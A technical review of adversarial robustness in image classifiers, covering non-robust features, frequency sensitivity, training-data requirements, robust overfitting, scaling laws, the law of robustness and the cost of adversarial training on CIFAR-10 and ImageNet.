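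Crawford and colleagues propose that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network with standard training can pick up the non-robust parts even from a "robust" dataset. To check this, they used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset. Its images looked much more like those made with a standard network than those made with an adversarially trained one.

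Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network instead of changing a useful feature of the data. To identify these, Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If an attack barely affected the other four, they counted it as exploiting a quirk. Against a standard network, about half of the successful attacks at 1/255 were of this kind, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At that budget, attacks on standard networks therefore work almost entirely through features that networks share. The smallest change that altered these shared features averaged 0.013 per pixel for standard networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training made the features about four times as hard to change.

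*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. The paper proposes that non-robust features are harmful both because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere more with other features.

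### Which frequencies do networks use?

If fine texture explained the gap between the datasets, MNIST networks should rely on coarse patterns and ImageNet networks on fine ones. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how sensitive networks are to coarse and fine patterns. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). For each narrow band of frequencies, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change within that band that altered the network's label. They call the length of this change the margin. A small margin means the network is sensitive to that band, presumably because it learned useful features there.

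MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while CIFAR-10 networks had nearly the same margins at all frequencies. By this measure, ImageNet is more like MNIST than like CIFAR-10, which contradicts the simplest version of the texture explanation.

Two further experiments indicate that the margins depend on the images and not just on the type of network. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the pattern of margins on MNIST and ImageNet roughly reversed. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the new network was insensitive to them, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about three points lower. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images did depend on high frequencies, scoring just 27.45% on images without them.

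The ImageNet result doesn't completely rule out texture, because what counts as "high frequency" depends on image size. A 32×32 picture can hold at most about 16 full waves across, which is only about a seventh of the maximum for a 224×224 picture. Much of the fine detail on CIFAR-10 would therefore count as low frequency on ImageNet, and the texture of a dog's coat might too. A broad pattern can also be non-robust if it is faint. Still, the measurements suggest that standard ImageNet networks depend little on the finest patterns.

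Adversarial training increased the margins on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the network stopped using high-frequency features that a standard network relies on, even though the training attacks had changed mostly low frequencies. This is direct evidence that adversarial training makes networks discard useful features. But the loss of high frequencies probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Removing them from the training images lowered clean accuracy by about three points, while adversarial training lowered it by nearly eight in the 2017 CIFAR-10 network.

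### Is the conflict in the images or in the training?

Yang and colleagues argue that networks lose accuracy because current methods train them poorly, not because robustness and accuracy conflict. They point out that the classes in the standard datasets are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, whereas the classes in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues overlap. The proof for that problem also needs a perturbation budget as large as the distance between the class averages.

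The comparison with real images isn't quite fair, because two photographs of cats can be as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. Images can be far apart even when the features that separate their classes are small.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence from training. They added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step and often helps it generalize. With TRADES on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33 points to 8. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best TRADES network's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 43%. Still, a conflict built into the images can't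 explain the accuracy that TRADES networks regained when dropout was added.

Tsipras and colleagues wrote that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get their accuracy from non-robust features and lose some of it without those features. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Non-robust features can therefore make standard networks vulnerable without forcing robust networks to be less accurate.

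The two explanations are compatible if robust features exist but are harder to learn. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a network that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each training image, and so needs more images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* supports the claim that such a network gets less information from each image. It finds that some directions in which images vary only slightly help ordinary classifiers on new images but do not help robust ones.

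The artificial problem also leaves out much of what happens with photographs. In that problem, adversarial training makes clean and robust accuracy equal, so the attack adds no errors. On the best CIFAR-10 model, the attack raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. Giving up weak features can help explain why a robust classifier makes more mistakes on clean images, but it doesn't explain this increase under attack. One possible explanation is that networks learn features that are robust on the training images but not on new ones.

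### Do robust ImageNet models see what people see?

People can still recognize photographs after the small changes that fool standard networks. Adversarially trained networks seem closer to people in some ways. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of these networks highlight edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of standard networks look like noise. Large adversarial changes to their inputs also often produce pictures that people would assign to the class the network now predicts. These findings suggest that robust networks may have learned the features that people use.

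Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four models adversarially trained at 4/255 and compared them two at a time. A search program adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator, until the two models confidently classified the resulting image differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The 1,008 images made this way covered every pair of models and every ordered pair of classes from a list of eight.

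Sixty people then sorted the images into the two classes and stated how sure they were. Ten people judged each image. The table shows how often each model's classifications matched theirs on the images designed to make that model's classification differ from another model's.

| Model | Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
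| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images weren't simply too confusing. Even when all ten people agreed, the models agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time, which is about the same as guessing.

The four scores must average about 50%, because exactly one of the two models agrees with each answer, but individual models can score higher or lower. In a simulation, a model whose categories matched people's would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have lowered the others' scores. None of the four stood out, including the two with much higher robust accuracy.

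Seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure of typical agreement. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

These results are consistent with the models' measured robustness, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only within the budget around its training photographs, and the generated images can lie far outside it. A feature can withstand every change of 4/255 and still not be one that people use. The study included no models with standard training, so it doesn't test whether adversarial training brings models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people usually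 agreed with the robust model when it disagreed with a non-robust one.

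## How much training data robustness needs

Robust accuracy differs greatly between MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though each has 50,000 to 60,000 training images. This may be because some datasets need more images than others to train a robust network. On CIFAR-10, a network can become robust on nearly all of its training photographs and still misclassify more than half of new ones under attack, which is the usual sign of too few examples. On MNIST, a network is almost as robust on new digits as on the ones it was trained on.

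### A problem where one example is enough, until someone attacks

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues worked out the sample complexity (the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy) of two artificial problems.

In the first, each example has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. The values are

x = yθ + σg

where θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know, with entries of typical size 1, and g is independent random noise. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, for example, the noise in each value is five times the size of the pattern.

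One example is still enough for good clean accuracy. The learner multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. On a new example with label +1, the pattern contributes about d = 10,000 to the score, because the pattern in w matches the pattern in the new example in every entry. The noise terms partly cancel and have a standard deviation of about 2,600. The average score is therefore almost four standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is almost always right.

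An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise and average about 4 in absolute value, so that sum is about 41,000. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by about 10,200. This more than cancels the 10,000 from the pattern, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

More examples solve the problem. Averaging n of them divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the attacker has less to exploit. With four examples, the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. In general, the attack takes away about ε · d · σ/√n, which has to stay below d. So n must be larger than about ε²σ², and because σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed is

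n ≈ constant × ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm avoids the need for extra data. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm does barely better than guessing under attack, averaged over the possible patterns. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because one fixed change for each class is enough.

In the second problem, every value is +1 or −1, like a black or white MNIST pixel, and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for good clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Two problems that need the same amount of data for clean accuracy can therefore need very different amounts for robustness.

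### Smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether real images behave this way by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN. For each subset and attack budget, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training budgets, so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't look like a shortage of data. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. Only SVHN was large enough for accuracy to level off, and clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did.

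They then replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(1 − x − ε). The first removes small changes to black pixels, and the second removes small changes to white ones. With these filters, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it came close to the best published results even with standard training. The same filters made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are neither black nor white. MNIST's pixel values therefore make it easier to defend, partly because a network needs fewer examples to become robust.

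### When robustness needs exponentially many examples

The amount of training data needed for robustness can grow much faster than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, describes artificial problems in which standard learning is easy, but robust learning takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

1. Choose d − 1 values at random, each +1 or −1. There are 2^(d−1) possible combinations.
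2. Assign each combination a label at random, once and for all. This table of labels is the rule that a robust classifier has to learn.
3. Add one last value, which is tiny but always has the same sign as the label.

An attacker can set the last value to zero, so that the learner has only the table to predict from. Since the table is random, the learner can't infer unseen entries from the ones it has seen. With n training examples, it sees at most n of the 2^(d−1) combinations and has to guess the rest. With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 values are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%, and each further value doubles the number of examples needed for the same accuracy.

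Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many training examples are always enough, provided that a robust classifier exists and pixel values are bounded. With that many, nearly every new image is close to a training image of its own class, and copying the label of the nearest training image is robust. This method is impractical, since they estimate from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that it would need more than 10³¹ photographs.

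Their experiments on real images measured robustness differently from the benchmarks, mostly using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. This makes it possible to prove that no ℓ2 change of up to 36/255 alters the label, so the scores below are guarantees that don't depend on any attack. The networks were not adversarially trained, so the results apply to adversarial training only by analogy.

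On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised this guaranteed accuracy by about five points. Training for more epochs on the smaller sets kept computation constant, and more computation without more images helped much less. The results on the three datasets look like parts of one S-shaped curve. CIFAR-100 starts on the flat part at the bottom, where a few more images hardly help, CIFAR-10 is on the steep part, and MNIST approaches the flat part at the top.

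CIFAR-10 also has something like the tiny last value. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are independent directions of variation, and sorted them from strongest to weakest. They then trained networks on only some of these directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variation | Clean accuracy, standard network | Guaranteed accuracy, training images | Guaranteed accuracy, test images |
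|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The weakest directions hold only 2% of the variation but give a standard network 85% clean accuracy. They are useless for robustness even on the training images, where robust accuracy is 9%, no better than guessing. A network can be robust on the 16 strongest directions for most training images, but this carries over poorly to new images. The directions in between matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy. Leaving them out lowers guaranteed accuracy on test images from 62% to 35%, but lowers a standard network's clean accuracy only from 94% to 86%. Robustness still takes much less data on photographs than on the random table, since 50,000 photographs are enough for 62% guaranteed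 accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Continuing to train a network after it fits its training images rarely hurts with standard training, but it does with adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declined for the rest of training. In a similar run by Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy ended at about 97% on the training images and 47% on test images.

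The table gives test accuracy at the point where robust accuracy peaked and at the end of training. The attack was PGD.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Clean, at the peak | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

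On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by about seven or eight points, so anyone measuring only clean accuracy would have missed the drop.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues kept the network from the point where its robust accuracy peaked, ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, which most researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. They used test images to find the peak, which inflates the result, but using 1,000 held-out training images instead gave almost the same accuracy. Weight penalties, blanking out patches of the training images, and blending pairs of them did no better than stopping early.

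Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With early stopping alone, a ResNet-18 reached 53.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by a standard network raised this to 59.8%. Larger networks also overfitted but reached higher peak robust accuracy, so the overfitting isn't simply a result of networks being too large for the data.

### Adversarial training can backfire when data are scarce

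With very few training images, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, against an attacker who may black out any 2×2 square. In all four architectures they compared, robust accuracy was two to eight percentage points lower than with standard training. For VGG11, it fell from 45% to 37%. The attack changed the network's answer on 34% of images instead of 43%, but clean accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, which outweighed the benefit. With enough images, adversarial training helped as usual.

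This can happen in a simple model where one value of each example gives the label and all the others are noise. If there are fewer examples than values, the noise also separates the training examples by chance. The attack shrinks the informative value during training but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier learns to rely more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this setting, robust error rises steadily with the attack budget used in training.

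The result holds for attacks on the object itself, such as blacking out part of it, blurring it or changing its lighting. An ℓ∞ attacker can also alter every noisy value, so adversarial training encourages the classifier to ignore those values. Adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks helps on all the standard datasets at full size, so this effect doesn't explain the gap between them.

### What extra images bought on CIFAR-10

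The best CIFAR-10 model from 2019 on RobustBench has 59.53% robust accuracy and used extra, unlabelled photographs. Its makers trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, used it to label the photographs, and then used adversarial training on both sets. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, which used no extra images, has 53.42% on the same leaderboard. Later work mostly used synthetic images from diffusion models, which are programs that learn to turn random noise into pictures. The current leader used 300 million of these synthetic images and has 73.71% robust accuracy.

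Data explains only part of the 14 points gained since 2019, because the networks also grew. A comparison within one 2024 paper comes closer to isolating the effect of added images. Its WideResNet-28-10 scores 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images, while its slightly larger WideResNet-34-10 scores 57.09% without extra images. So the synthetic images added at least ten points, unless the smaller network has some unrelated advantage.

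The gain is surprising because such generators typically learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so the synthetic images can't contain much information about cats or trucks that the originals lack. Evidently, adversarial training can't extract all the useful information from the 50,000 images directly, and a generator makes more of it available. A real photograph still helps more than a synthetic image. With the same recipe and architecture, extra photographs gave 66.56% and a million synthetic images gave 64.20%.

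### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on three variables:

- N, the number of parameters in the network, from 6 million to 316 million;
- D, the number of training images, from 5 million to 100 million, nearly all synthetic images that the network sees only once;
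- FID, a measure of how far the statistics of the synthetic images are from those of real ones, where 0 is a perfect match and their best generator scored 1.65.

They trained networks with many combinations of the three and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

with B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third, E, remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. A second fit converts the loss, L, to robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. The attack was a version of PGD that gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack.

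Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. With the best generator, going from 10 million to 100 million images raises predicted robust accuracy by 5.7 points, and increasing that to a billion adds only 3.4 more. With unlimited images and parameters, accuracy would level off at about 84% with that generator and at about 90% with perfect synthetic images. Getting near 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model.

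One practical test supports the formula, which implied that the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, with the same total computation, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. The plateau is much less certain because it lies far outside the range of the experiments. A small error in E would move it by several points, and a better training method could change the formula altogether.

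### Attacked images that fool people

A limit near 90% would make sense if some attacked images no longer show their original class. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong to three members of their own group and to GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like a dog.

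If people also classified correctly the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Attacks at 8/255 sometimes change an image so that its label no longer fits. Leaving out these invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, so part of the remaining shortfall on CIFAR-10 is a fault of the test.

The match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck, because three colleagues are a small sample and the attack targeted the model, not them. The human score also isn't an upper limit for every possible classifier. In CIFAR-10, training images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as the largest distance at which an attacker at 8/255 could make them identical. An image of a horse altered to look like a dog is therefore still closer to the original horse image than to any dog in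 the training set, and a classifier could in principle use that to label it correctly. But the classifier would then have to disagree with what people see, which isn't the goal.

### Is 1.28 million images a lot?

ImageNet has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but fewer per class, about 1,280 compared with 5,000. Neither count alone shows whether ImageNet has enough data for robust training. If classes share robust features, such as legs, wheels or the outline of a dog, the total matters most, because a network can learn those features from many classes at once. Telling 120 dog breeds apart under attack probably depends more on the number of images of each breed.

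Theory gives only a rough guide to how much data ImageNet needs. In the first artificial problem that Schmidt and colleagues study, moving from CIFAR-10's input dimension to ImageNet's multiplies the number of examples needed by seven, with the same limit on the perturbation. But that problem has independent noise in every value, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly alike. The formula also ignores the variety of images within a class. An ImageNet dog may be large or small, in any pose and against any background, and a network has to learn to resist attacks on all of these pictures.

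The fall in robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% in the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the largest of the four falls, is the most direct evidence that ImageNet is short of data. Even 1.28 million photographs did not stop a ResNet-50 from overfitting. The size of the fall is less reliable, because some of it may come from unstable training. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of starting afresh, and the results swung widely from epoch to epoch. Clean accuracy also dropped by 13.5 points, which didn't happen on CIFAR-10.

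The best CIFAR-10 model learned ten broad classes at 32×32 pixels from 300 million different images, and the fitted formula still predicts gains from more. By that standard, ImageNet's 1.28 million images are very few for 1,000 classes at 224×224. The ImageNet record suggests that more data helps, since it came from a model trained on more than a billion web images. But that model was also far larger than its predecessors, so we can't tell from its score how much the images contributed. Adversarially training one network on a tenth, a third and all of ImageNet, with the same number of weight updates each time, would show how steeply robust accuracy is still rising at 1.28 million images.

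## Model size, computing cost and adversarial training at large scale

The ImageNet model with 71.0% robust accuracy has a billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the 2017 MNIST network. Robust classifiers tend to need more parameters than ordinary ones, and adversarial training multiplies the computation for each weight update several times. For years, ImageNet researchers therefore used small networks, weak attacks and short training runs, which limited the early results.

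### Why a robust classifier can need a larger network

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its predicted label changes. Suppose two images of class A lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and an image of class B lies at (2, 1). A straight line at height 0.5 separates the classes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.9 can change each coordinate by up to 0.9, which can move an image anywhere in a square around its original point. The three squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But B's square extends down to height 0.1, while the A squares on either side extend up to 0.9, so no straight line can separate B's square from both A squares. The boundary has to bend around B, and a network needs more units to produce more bends.

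Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a tiny network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, or roughly 13,000 parameters. This network could classify digits accurately after standard training, but after PGD training at a budget of 0.3 it gave every image the same label. They then repeatedly doubled the width of every layer, and the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew. Four doublings give the network that scored 89.3%, which has about 3.3 million parameters.

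On CIFAR-10, making a ResNet ten times as wide raised its clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The loss on attacked training images fell from 1.11 to 0.02. The extra width let the network fit its training images under attack, but little of that robustness carried over to new images.

Model size helps more when there are enough training images. Croce and colleagues list three CIFAR-10 networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained with 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy is 58.50% for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 with about 36 million, and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16 with about 267 million. Clean accuracy differs by only 1.4 points, so nearly all the gain comes from better resistance to the attack.

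In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones looked for places where a robust decision boundary has to bend. For each training image, they took its closest neighbours from another class and found which weighted average of those neighbours was closest to the image. A flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side has all their weighted averages on that side too. If the image is less than half as far from the closest average as from the closest neighbour, then at some perturbation budgets a robust boundary exists but can't be flat.

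This happened for 20% of the pairs of an image and another class in SVHN, 5.9% in CIFAR-10, 0.2% in Fashion-MNIST and none in MNIST. The order of the last three datasets matches how hard they are to defend. But the test can miss bends, and experiments by Mądry and colleagues show that robust networks need extra capacity even on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the closest blend was 0.578 away in the ℓ2 norm, so the test finds no forced bends at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Most of the CIFAR-10 blends that Kienitz and colleagues inspected were blurs with no recognizable object, and it is debatable whether a classifier should give them the original label.

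### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general result in 2021, known as the law of robustness. Take n training examples with d values each, scaled so that a typical example has length 1, and suppose the labels contain some random noise. Let L be the most that a model's output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. A small L means that small attacks can't change the output much. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels so closely that it also fits some of the noise, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

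L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting the labels of n training examples takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant close to 1, takes about nd, where d is the input dimension.

1. Choose one function with a small L before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, which means that such a function has almost the same value at nearly every random input. The chance that its value at a given input is far from the average is about e^(−d/L²).
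2. To fit the noise, the function has to be far from its average, in the right direction, on a large share of the n examples. The chance of this is about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions.
4. One of them is likely to fit only if e^p is at least as large as e^(nd/L²). This requires p ≥ nd/L², which gives the formula.

To apply the law to images, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixel values with a smaller "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. For MNIST they took 15 to 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters for 60,000 digits. In the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and kept rising up to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images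 and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. That gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as in any network that researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet.

Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison speculative, and the ImageNet estimate is especially sensitive to its inputs. The benchmark has 1.28 million training images rather than 14 million, which lowers the estimate about tenfold. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that dimension, 50 million parameters would be enough, which is fewer than many robust ImageNet networks already have. With all 150,528 pixel values, the law would require 190 billion parameters.

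The law also depends heavily on isoperimetry, which photographs may not satisfy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves only that L is at least of order n^(1/d). For MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixel values, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so this bound rules out almost nothing. The paper concludes that about n parameters may be enough for general data.

Even where the law holds, it gives only the minimum number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, and adversarial training may fail to find such a fit with that many. The law also covers only the training images. Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness on those images relates to robustness on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy training labels too closely must have a higher loss under attack on new examples than on the training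 examples. A larger network can therefore satisfy the law and still overfit.

### What adversarial training costs

With a k-step attack, each weight update takes about k + 1 times as much computation as in standard training, or 41 times as much for the 40-step attack on MNIST. This was feasible because the images and the network were small.

An ImageNet crop has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit and, with three colour channels instead of one, 192 times as many values. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels, while the colour channels affect only the first layer. ImageNet also has 21 times as many training images. With the same convolutional layers and the same attack, one pass through the training set therefore takes about 1,400 times as much computation on ImageNet as on MNIST. ImageNet also needs a much larger network, which increases the computation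 further.

One-step attacks reduce the computation most, to only twice that of standard training per update. *Fast is better than free* trained its ImageNet network this way. One-step attacks risk catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12/255 led to 80.23% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while two modified one-step methods kept 30% and 32% robust accuracy. The risk is smaller at 4/255, ImageNet's usual budget, where even plain FGSM training reached 61.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

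Limited computing power still restricted the choice of networks and attacks in 2023. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) covers 55 ImageNet models but applies its own adversarial training to only four families of networks because the training takes so much computation. To save time, the training attack takes three steps, each two thirds of the perturbation budget. The ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues used had a shorter training schedule than their Swin-L, so the architecture doesn't explain the whole difference in robust accuracy.

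### From ResNet-50 to Swin-L

The table shows progress on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, using scores from Croce and colleagues. None of these networks were adversarially trained on images from outside ImageNet. The ConvNeXt networks started from weights produced by standard training.

| Year | Network | Parameters (millions, approximate) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
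| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 26 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | 26 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 28 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 89 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 198 | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 197 | 78.92% | 59.56% |

More than half of the gain in robust accuracy since 2020 came with hardly any extra parameters. ConvNeXt-T is about the same size as ResNet-50, but its robust accuracy is 14.5 points higher than the 2020 ResNet-50's. Swin-L, which has seven times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T, scores another 10.1 points higher.

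Singh and colleagues, who trained the ConvNeXt networks in the table, credit their results to pre-trained starting weights, heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and longer training. They also replaced the usual first layer, which shrinks the image abruptly, with a ConvStem, a series of layers that shrink it gradually. This change raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and from 48.6% to 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T. The improvement didn't depend on long attacks, since the training attack took only two steps.

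Larger networks also tend to lose less clean accuracy in adversarial training. The next table gives clean accuracies after standard and adversarial training, taken from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 6.9 |
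| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 4.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 |

The accuracy loss shrinks as models get larger in all three families. This is expected if robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification, because a small network then has to give up more accuracy to become robust. Wide-ResNet-50 is an exception: it loses 11.4 points despite being larger than ResNet-152. Its standard version scores an unusually high 81.5%, perhaps because of a better training recipe.

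### Training on a billion images

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters. Wang and colleagues then trained ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with 1,013 million parameters, on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they used a two-stage method called AdvXL. The long first stage uses small images and weak attacks, and the short second stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks.

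Wang and colleagues tested the attack schedule on ViT-B/16, a network about a twelfth the size of ViT-g/14. With a three-step attack in the second stage, the number of attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three, although three steps doubled the computation. The number of steps mattered more in the second stage, where reducing it from three to one lowered robust accuracy from 52.5% to 50.6% and raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 75.0%.

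Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues also needed a different loss. They used a text encoder with fixed weights, a network that turns each caption into a list of numbers. They trained the image network to turn each attacked image into a list close to its own caption's list and far from those of the other captions in the batch. Each attack changed the image to make this match as poor as possible. The text encoder can also turn class names into lists of numbers, which serve as the weights of a classifier.

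The researchers calculate that reaching 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy took about 6.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 12 times as many as for Swin-L. They estimate that training on the same number of samples at full resolution, with strong attacks throughout, would have required about 20 times more computation.

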